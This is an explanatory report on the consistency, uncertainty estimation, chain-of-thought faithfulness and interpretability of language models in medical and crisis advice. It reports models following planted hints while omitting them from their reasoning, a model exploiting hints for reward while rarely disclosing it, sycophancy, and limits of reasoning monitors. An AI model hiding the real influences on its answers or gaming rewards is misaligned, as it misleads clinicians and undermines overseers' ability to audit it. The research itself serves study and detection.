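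But this does not justify advice to move ships closer on one run and further away on the next. Even if both options were equally good, each answer recommended only one, so the president would not have learned that the choice was close. A better answer would set out both options and explain why it is difficult to choose between them. A model that did this every time would give consistent answers, even though the decision remained open.

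A second reply is that like cases should be treated alike. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a bank whose disclosures depend on how a customer phrases the question, which could break the rules. This argument is strongest when people have equal claims. Two customers with the same loan are entitled to the same information, and neither should lose out by chance. The argument is weaker in a single crisis with one president to advise, although two commanders who consult the same model about the same incident still need compatible answers.

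High-stakes decisions must also be open to review. An investigator who asks why a commander moved the ships needs to know what the model advised and whether it would advise the same again. A stored copy of the prompt and answer shows what it advised. If the software gives identical output for identical input, rerunning the prompt can confirm that the record is genuine, but it does not show whether the answer was typical. To find that out, the investigator has to run the prompt many times with sampling switched on and try other wordings. The review can be repeatable even if single answers vary, as long as each set of runs gives the same mix of answers.

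How much variation is acceptable depends on what varies. Jensen and colleagues set no acceptable level and had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Experts would probably disagree on many of the scenarios too. But no escalation and a nuclear threat seem unlikely to be equally good responses to the same crisis, so the 11% of prompts that produced both are more worrying than the 57% without full agreement. Frequent disagreement among a model's answers can also be a useful warning that the model is unsure.

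A model can be consistent and still give bad advice. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on the crisis prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) provides a clearer example, because its medical exam questions have right answers. Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, gave the same wrong answer in all five styles of prompt on 77 of 200 questions. A doctor who checked one of these answers by rewording the question would have seen the same wrong answer again and trusted it more.

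*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that more self-consistent models tend to be more vulnerable to known clinical mistakes, after controlling for medical knowledge. The association holds between models, not within a single one, so it does not show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe. But a hospital choosing between two models should not assume that the more consistent one makes fewer dangerous errors.

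## Consistency as a sign of confidence: asking the same question many times

Disagreement among a model's answers to the same question can be a sign of doubt, so a pharmacist who gets "5 mg" on all ten tries has more reason to trust it than one who gets it on seven. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. The score is meant to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with the random draw. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein mutation and sometimes a different one.

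### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Semantic entropy applies this to the meanings of a model's answers, in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers that entail each other. As replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together.
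3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the model's developer does not reveal probabilities, use each group's share of the answers instead, which works about as well.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = − Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

If seven of the pharmacist's ten answers recommend 5 mg, two recommend 10 mg and one recommends 2.5 mg, the three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If all ten recommend 5 mg, the entropy is 0.

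Entropy over wordings would be misleading here. If ten answers recommended 5 mg in ten different sentences, a program that treated each sentence as a separate outcome would report an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers, even though they all gave the same dose.

The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave the year in some answers and the exact date in others. The year does not entail the date, so the program split the answers into two groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

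### From a score to a decision

To use the score, a developer sets a threshold above which the system abstains. The table uses a threshold of 0.6 nats.

| How ten answers split into groups | Semantic entropy (nats) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Answer |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | Answer |
| 8, 2 | 0.50 | Answer |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | Abstain |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | Abstain |

The right threshold depends on how the model performs on questions with known answers. Suppose a hospital tries 1,000 such questions and the model gets 700 right. If 600 questions score below the threshold and the model gets 540 of those right, abstaining on the other 400 raises accuracy from 70% to 90% but withholds 160 right answers.

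The last two rows of the table show a weakness of the score. An even split has lower entropy than a 7-2-1 split, so with a threshold of 0.75 the system would answer when its best answer has 50% support but abstain when it has 70%. This is because entropy describes the question as a whole, not any one answer. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between uncertainty, which belongs to a prompt, and confidence, which belongs to a single answer. For a user who wants to know how far to trust "5 mg", the share of samples that agree with it may be a better measure.

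### Detection and cost

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and simple mathematics problems. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes when given them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and subject, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, meaning that a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time.

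The alternatives to semantic entropy scored lower. Entropy over wordings scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true, with several marked examples in the prompt, scored 0.698. A probe trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different source than its training questions. Unlike the probe, semantic entropy needs no training on marked answers.

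For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people. A program split the biographies into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. On 150 claims checked by hand, this method detected errors better than asking the model directly whether a claim was true.

The method takes a lot of computation. For a short question, the model generates ten samples in addition to the answer the user sees. The program compares each new sample with one member of every existing group. This takes 9 comparisons if all ten samples agree and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison can take two calls to another language model, since entailment has to hold in both directions.

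### Cheaper scores and calibrated ones

Several later methods avoid repeated sampling. Semantic entropy probes estimate the score from a model's internal activity in a single pass, according to the survey in *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026). HALT, which also reads internal activity, reached an AUROC of 0.877 on a 7-billion-parameter model, although it was tested on different questions from those in the *Nature* paper. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot do not have.

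Ermilova and colleagues use a larger "expert" model to train a scorer for a smaller one. After training, the scorer needs only one answer from the smaller model and a record of that model's internal activity. The scorer added most to ordinary confidence measures in medicine and programming, and its results in mathematics were mixed. But the training counts a word as correct only if the expert wrote the same word in the same place, so a correct answer in different words can still be counted as wrong. A further step trained on marked answers may only partly correct this.

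Low entropy also does not indicate how likely the answer is to be true. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* addresses this gap for decisions with a fixed list of possible states. In its illustration, a model assessing a patient gives "urgent review" a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%. When the prompt is reworded, the probabilities become 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total for the urgent phrases is still 60%.

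The method then fits a correction on cases where the right probabilities are known, which might turn the 60% into a 51% chance that the patient's case is urgent. In tests on financial text and simulated cases, the resulting probabilities were better than the percentages the models stated and mostly stayed the same under paraphrasing, but the order of the evidence still affected them. The method needs a list of possible answers in advance, so it suits a clinic with a known set of options but not open questions.

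### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy cannot detect a falsehood that the model has learned. If a misconception appears often enough in the training data, the model will give it in all ten samples and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how far this limits the method. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature 0. In two families of open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of models' errors as models improve. The sampling temperature was only 0.5, and some of these errors would probably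 have been inconsistent at a temperature of 1.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is no better than chance. This follows almost from the definition, because self-consistent errors have an entropy close to zero and no correct answer can have an entropy below zero. Probes of the model's internal activity, when trained and tested on the same type of question, scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. The internal activity therefore contains some sign of self-consistent errors even when the model's answers do not.

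*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports how often models consistently give the same wrong answer. In a university course, 53 participants put very hard science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, sampling 50 answers each time. On the multiple-choice science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. These confident errors made up about 37% of all cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate, at 52% compared with 48%.

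These questions were chosen to be hard, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use, and the models date from 2025. The comparison between the two models matters more, because a buyer who judged quality by agreement would have picked the model with more consistent answers, even though it was no more accurate than the other.

More samples would not have solved the problem. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much agreement on wrong answers would arise if a model had fixed probabilities of giving each answer to a question and drew every answer independently. These assumptions reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in Ding's data on the science questions, and nearly all of the agreement in the paper's own tests of five open models. If a model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time, fifty samples will estimate that rate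 more precisely than ten, but they will not show that the answer is wrong. Agreement still carried information about whether answers were correct, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85.

A model may repeat an error even when it can produce the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that three small models consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then looked for other prompts that led to wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports a similar range, 10% to 40%, and finds that such errors persist whatever the certainty threshold. Asking the question directly would expose these errors, but repeating the same prompt would not.

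A second model can also help detect self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues added a probe that read a second model's internal activity, detection of these errors improved in every test. But Ding found that GPT-4.1 models and two Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain. Multiple-choice questions make such matches more likely, and models trained on similar texts may also learn the same misconceptions.

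### When consistency hides uncertainty

The easiest way to make a model consistent is to lower its temperature, but this also reduces the spread that semantic entropy measures. If the choice between doses depends on a single word, a temperature of 0.5 changes the 70%, 20% and 10% split to 91%, 7% and 2%. The entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35 nats, even though the model has no more information about the patient. At a temperature of zero, the entropy is zero.

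A system can avoid this conflict by generating the displayed answer and the samples used for scoring at different temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues generated the answer they graded at a temperature of 0.1 and the ten samples at 1. A hospital could do the same, and its staff would see a stable answer, with a separate warning when the samples disagree.

Post-training causes a harder problem because it can remove the variation in answers from the model itself. Liu sampled ten answers per question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the post-trained version. When all the answers fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong. Raising the temperature helped little. In a larger test, 38% of questions still produced a single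 group at a temperature of 1.5.

A model that knows the answer should repeat it, so a single group is not a fault in itself. How often all the answers fall into one group also depends on the grouping method and the model. In the larger test, at a temperature of 1, grouping answers by shared word pairs produced a single group for 40% of questions, while grouping them by meaning did so for 79%. Post-trained models from other families had rates of only 0.5% to 5.5%. In one family, the rate rose from 1.5% to 4.0% when the developer trained the model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The loss of variety in answers therefore seems to depend on how the model is trained, and developers may be able to avoid much of it.

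Liu found that the model's word probabilities were still somewhat informative on the affected questions, with an AUROC of about 0.60. This signal is weak, but it requires no extra computation if the developer reveals the probabilities.

### The case for training models to agree

Pres and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers should train models for self-consistency. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, so it misses faults that appear only when someone compares answers. Their main example is sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to believe. If one pharmacist mentions expecting a dose of 5 mg, another mentions expecting 10 mg, and the model agrees with both, each reply may look reasonable on its own. The right dose doesn't depend on what the user expects, which is a good reason to train on related prompts together.

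They also argue that such training often needs no answer key, since it is easier to judge whether two answers agree than to write the right one. But a reward for agreement alone does not depend on whether the answers are correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong dose on 70% of runs, the right one on 20% and another wrong one on 10%. Two samples agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). The model could raise this to 100% by always giving the same one of the three doses, and training would tend to favour the one it already gives most often. The model would then always be wrong, with an entropy of zero.

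Pres and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They recommend combining the consistency reward with ordinary training, warn that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful, and say they do not want perfectly consistent models. They also cite a 2026 study in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built for the experiment.

The effect of the training depends on whether it compares individual answers or the mix of answers. Their general formula scores sampled answers to related prompts. A model might give 5 mg on 60% of runs and 10 mg on 40%, however the question is worded. Two of its samples would still disagree 48% of the time, so a reward for matching answers would push it to drop one dose. A developer could instead reward the model for giving the same mix of answers to both wordings. Pres and colleagues describe this aim for social bias,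 where the probabilities of the answers should stay about the same whatever the user's background. Applied to rewording, this approach would reduce the effect of the prompt while letting answers vary as much as before between runs, though measuring the mix takes more samples.

Another option is to let the answers converge and train the model to state its chance of success as a number, which would replace the lost warning. Pres and colleagues include this in their framework, but note that it needs an outside source of right answers. The training that makes answers agree doesn't need one.

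A developer who adds consistency training should measure both semantic entropy and the error rate on the same questions before and after. If entropy falls much more than the error rate, a hospital that keeps its old entropy threshold will accept wrong answers it used to reject.

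## Interpretability: whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

When a model gives the same wrong dose on all ten tries, comparing its answers won't reveal the error. A pharmacist could still spot a flaw in the model's written reasoning, but this helps only if that reasoning produced the dose. Many researchers assume that it did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 16 of 42 recent medical AI papers that used a model's written reasoning treated it as a form of interpretability.

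### The hint experiment

To test whether a model reports its real reasons, researchers plant one and see whether the model mentions it.

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint towards one wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option.
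4. They count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers that changed to the hinted option

If a hint changes 200 of a model's 1,000 answers to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, the rate is 25%. The other 800 questions do not count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

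In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put misleading patterns into prompts, for example in where the right answers to the sample questions appeared. The models followed these patterns but did not mention them in their reasoning.

The third step can fail. A model that sometimes answers B and sometimes C may answer C on the second run regardless of the professor's opinion, in which case its reasoning would be accurate without mentioning the professor. An experiment that asks each question only once with the hint and once without it counts such cases as unfaithful.

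### Reasoning models

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the experiment on two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

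Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. A reward for the final answer depends on neither what the reasoning mentions nor the model's stated confidence.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, and the rates also varied with the kind of hint.

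| Hint added to the question | Reasoning mentions it (%) |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9 |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer | 69.9 |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7 |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4 |

A sixth kind of hint moved the target option to the top of the list. Young left it out of this comparison because it added no text for the reasoning to mention.

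DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more kinds of reference to the hint. The choice of judge alone has a large effect. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search gave 74.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%, and a keyword search backed by three other models gave 82.6%.

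The last two methods disagreed most about the professor hints, at 53.9% and 97.3%. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model writes "the professor favours C, but I will work it out myself" and then arrives at C, the two methods can give opposite results. Some models' ranks also change greatly between the methods, although Young describes the ranking as stable. In his table, Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranks third and ninth. A hospital should not choose between models based on one such ranking.

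### What the reply leaves out

Developers of the leading commercial models withhold the full reasoning, so a clinician usually sees only the reply. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the reasoning with the reply. They added a false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. One version of the sentence gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the option was correct. They checked 1,153 of the questions to see how often the models mentioned the sentence, whether or not they had followed it.

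| Model | Followed false evidence (%) | Reply mentioned it (%) | Followed false assertion (%) | Reply mentioned it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63 | 90 | 73 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43 | 46 | 62 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 48 | 49 | 13 |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the evidence, and they mentioned the assertion less often in their replies. The reasoning mentioned the false sentence far more often than the replies did, in 81% to 98% of cases. Young found a similar gap with a rough keyword count, which averaged about 87.5% for the reasoning and 28.6% for the final answer. He describes the models as suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that replies justify the answer briefly and omit most of the working, but either way the reader does not learn about the hint.

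GPT-5.4 followed the false assertion in 61% of the replies that did not mention it, so about 53% of all its replies in this condition repeated the false answer without disclosing its source. When given false evidence instead, the model followed it in only 2% of the replies that did not mention it. A clinician who sees only the reply cannot tell which situation applies.

GPT-5.4 chose the asserted option 71 percentage points more often than usual when the sentence cited an authority, but only 4 points more often when it cited the patient. A consultant's mistaken diagnosis, copied from one note to the next, may therefore do more harm than a patient's wrong guess.

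*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given a wrong hint on 100 medical exam questions, the models chose the hinted option between 74% and 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

### Removing or editing the reasons

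Other tests start from the reasons a model gives. Afolabi and colleagues ran a deletion test like that of Bolla and colleagues, but blanked out the parts of the question that the model's explanation relied on, one at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which may again be partly because some questions contain several clues to the same diagnosis.

Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but their figures do not support this. They compared the percentage of wrong answers that removals corrected with the percentage of right answers that removals spoiled, even though the models gave few wrong answers. GPT-5, for example, got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong. Correcting 30% of those 8 answers would gain about two right answers, while spoiling 5% of the other 92 would lose about five. The average accuracy of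 all three models fell slightly after the removals.

Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the right answer. If the answer never changes, the model probably did not depend on the text. But a model that corrects an inserted error will also give the same answer, even though it used the text.

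*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used neither hints nor edits, but looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might argue that drug A acts faster than drug B and then, when asked the reverse question, that B acts faster than A. Both arguments may read well, but something other than the facts about the drugs must have produced at least one of them. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less often than other models, but still did so sometimes.

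### Scoring medical explanations

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, combine plausibility and faithfulness into one score for medical explanations. Their plausibility score covers agreement with an expert's explanation and stability across runs and rewordings. They measure agreement as:

accuracy = similarity to the expert's text × (share of the model's medical terms that the expert also used)^0.2

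The second factor, which depends on shared medical terms, is needed because similarity programs score poor explanations too highly. On similarity alone, an empty explanation scored 0.31 and a passage of nonsense scored 0.88. The nonsense contained no medical terms, so it scored zero under the full formula. An explanation with a similarity of 0.8 that shares half of its medical terms with the expert's would score 0.8 × 0.87 = 0.70.

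The stability measure is much less strict. It is 1 minus the variance of the similarity scores, which lie between 0 and 1, so over a large set it can't fall below about 0.75. In one example, an explanation was coherent on the first run (similarity 0.87) but had become gibberish by the fifth (0.32). If the first four runs had all scored 0.87, the stability would still be about 0.95. A hospital would do better to count how many runs produce an unacceptable explanation.

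Shailya and colleagues define faithfulness more broadly than usual, to include how closely an explanation keeps to the task. In their main example, Gemma 7B's explanation of whether surgeons should transplant kidneys from elderly donors into young recipients scored 0.87 for plausibility, 0.47 for faithfulness and 0.61 overall. An explanation that scored 0.61 on both would get the same overall score but be less likely to mislead a doctor by sounding plausible, so the two scores are more useful when reported separately. Across six models and two medical datasets, general-purpose models tended to do better than medically trained ones, but their faithfulness was inconsistent.

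### Whether an omitted hint makes an explanation unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint experiment confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. No short text can list everything that affected an answer. A doctor who writes "low sodium, so I stopped the diuretic" leaves out a lot, but the stated reason may still be the real one.

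They took reasoning that had failed the hint experiment and gave it other tests, mainly using three small models. When they replaced the whole text with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the text. To do this, they gave the model the original question without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written when the hint was present:

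effect through the reasoning = probability of the hinted answer with that reasoning − its probability with the ordinary reasoning

If the two probabilities are 40% and 10%, the text has an effect of 30 percentage points. With the professor hint, this effect was positive for every small model and question set, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. Linzmayer and Elhadad found a similar effect in 40 medical explanations from their smallest model.

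This shows that the text influenced the answer. But a clinician who reads it sees a medical argument for C and does not learn that the model argued for C because of a remark in the prompt, which is what an auditor would want to know. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint experiment is a useful test of whether a model reports a known influence, but they object to calling every failure unfaithful.

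Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma 3 mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take the increase with more samples as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. But the chance would reach about 89% if each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and a doctor usually reads only one explanation.

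### Tasks that need written steps

A model's reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as an email containing a puzzle whose solution, plus 4, was the answer.

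METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written steps. In only three did the reasoning plausibly omit both the steps and any mention of the clue. A separate model, which saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly classified 96.2% of the runs without a clue.

The count of three depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", reasoning that calculates the result counts as faithful, even if the model writes that it saw the numbers in a dream. Under a strict definition, which requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also needed an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, and notes that this prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

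Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models on 60 questions each. When given simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points to 38, with GPT-5.5 the highest. When the hints required computation, the difference was at most 5 points. Dhoot warns that the models may have been unable to work out these hints, or less inclined to follow them, so the low figure alone does not prove that they reason more openly.

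Whether a task needs written steps also depends on the model. Most of the models needed them to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Models may therefore need written steps for fewer tasks as they improve. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less informative to monitors.

For a hospital, simple hints are more worrying than those that require calculation. A referral letter that names a diagnosis gives the model an answer it can adopt without working anything out, and its reasoning is least likely to mention the source of such an answer.

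### Reading the reasoning as a record

A clinician can still use a model's stated reasoning to find errors. If the reasoning misreads a blood test or gets a dose calculation wrong, the clinician can see the error whether or not that step produced the answer. If the reasoning cites a colleague's opinion as the reason for a diagnosis, the clinician knows to check that opinion. But reasoning that does not mention the opinion is weak evidence that the opinion did not affect the diagnosis.

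The full reasoning is worth keeping where the developer provides it. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, a second model that read an open model's reasoning, with guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the answers that the false sentence had corrupted and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. When it read only the replies, it caught at most 32%. If 100 of 1,000 answers were corrupted, checking the reasoning would catch 78 of them and raise 45 false alarms, which a hospital could probably manage to review.

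An auditor who needs to know why a model gave an answer should test the suspected cause directly. Suppose a patient's notes include a consultant's comment, "probable pulmonary embolism", and the model agrees, citing only breathlessness and a fast heart rate. The auditor can run the same prompt 20 times with the comment and 20 times without it. If the model diagnoses an embolism 19 times with the comment and 6 times without, the comment had a large effect, even though the model didn't cite it. The hospital needs the stored prompt and the same version of the model to run this test. The test can only detect causes the auditor thinks to check, which is one reason researchers also study the model's internals.

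## Interpretability: the internal mechanism behind "I don't know"

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When researchers asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and said it had no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. But when they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside any conversation, it continued with "Pickleball".

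In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for the cause of these differences. A model trained to predict text will tend to guess, as it does with birthdays, so they searched for what stops it. They found that the model declines to answer by default in a conversation, and that internal signals of a familiar name suppress this default. Hallucination can therefore occur when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question.

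### From internal activity to a tested explanation

The method has five steps, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out in full.

1. **Record the activations.** A model processes each token through a series of layers, and the activations are the long lists of numbers that the layers produce. Single numbers are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons (its basic computing units), so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.
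2. **Find features.** Researchers train a second program, a sparse dictionary, to describe this activity using only a few items at a time from a very large set. The items are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.
3. **Build a replacement model.** They replace the neurons with features that imitate the neurons' output. For each prompt, they add correction terms for whatever the features get wrong.
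4. **Draw a graph of influences.** Each arrow shows how strongly one feature raises or lowers another, or the probability of a word. A program removes the weakest features and arrows.
5. **Intervene.** The researchers change a feature's activity in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The simplest kind of sparse dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce the activations themselves. Its training minimises two things at once:

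loss = (activations − reconstruction)² + λ × number of active features

A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku instead approximates the neurons' output. It has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token.

In one example, the model completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, since the prompt still mentioned only Dallas.

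### How a familiar name suppresses the default

For the question about Michael Batkin, the graph contained a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". The conversation format activates these features, and features for unfamiliar names activate them further. For the question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group.

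Each arrow in the graph has a strength equal to the activity of the source feature times a weight, and the arrows into a feature add up:

input to a feature = Σ (activity of source × weight)

The feature is active only if the total is above a threshold. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of zero to show how this could produce three different outcomes. The third row concerns Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher.

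| Question | Conversation format | Unfamiliar name | Known answer | Total input to "can't answer" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | +5 | +3 | 0 | 8 | Declines |
| Jordan's sport | +5 | 0 | −10 | −5 | Answers correctly |
| A paper by Karpathy | +5 | 0 | −6 | −1 | Answers incorrectly |

When asked to name one of Karpathy's papers, the real model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, the model declined, and none of those features were active.

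Lindsey and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing the features:

- Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, including chess.
- Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" in place of "Basketball".
- Activating them in the Batson question made the model invent an answer.
- Suppressing them strongly in the Karpathy question eventually made the model decline.

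Contrary to expectation, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy result is therefore suggestive but does not prove that name recognition alone caused the error.

### The same signal in other models

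Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had reported similar features in models from other companies, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separated the two groups:

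separation = share of unknown names that activate the feature − share of known names that do

A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers also checked the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

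To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction, d, to the model's activity:

new activity = old activity + α × d

Steering the smallest Gemma 2 model with the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Preventing the model from using that feature's direction made it decline far less often. These effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The experiments also included steering with ten random features for comparison.

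These experiments make the general finding more convincing, because a different team obtained it with different models. However, Ferrando and colleagues could make Gemma decline a question about a famous basketball player by activating the unknown-name feature, while the same approach did not make Claude decline a question about Jordan. The difference may be due to how strongly they activated the feature, which was about twice the size of the model's total activity at that point.

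In Gemma, post-training seems to have connected "I don't know" to a distinction the base model already made. The researchers found the features with dictionaries trained on the base model, yet the same features affected whether the post-trained model declined to answer.

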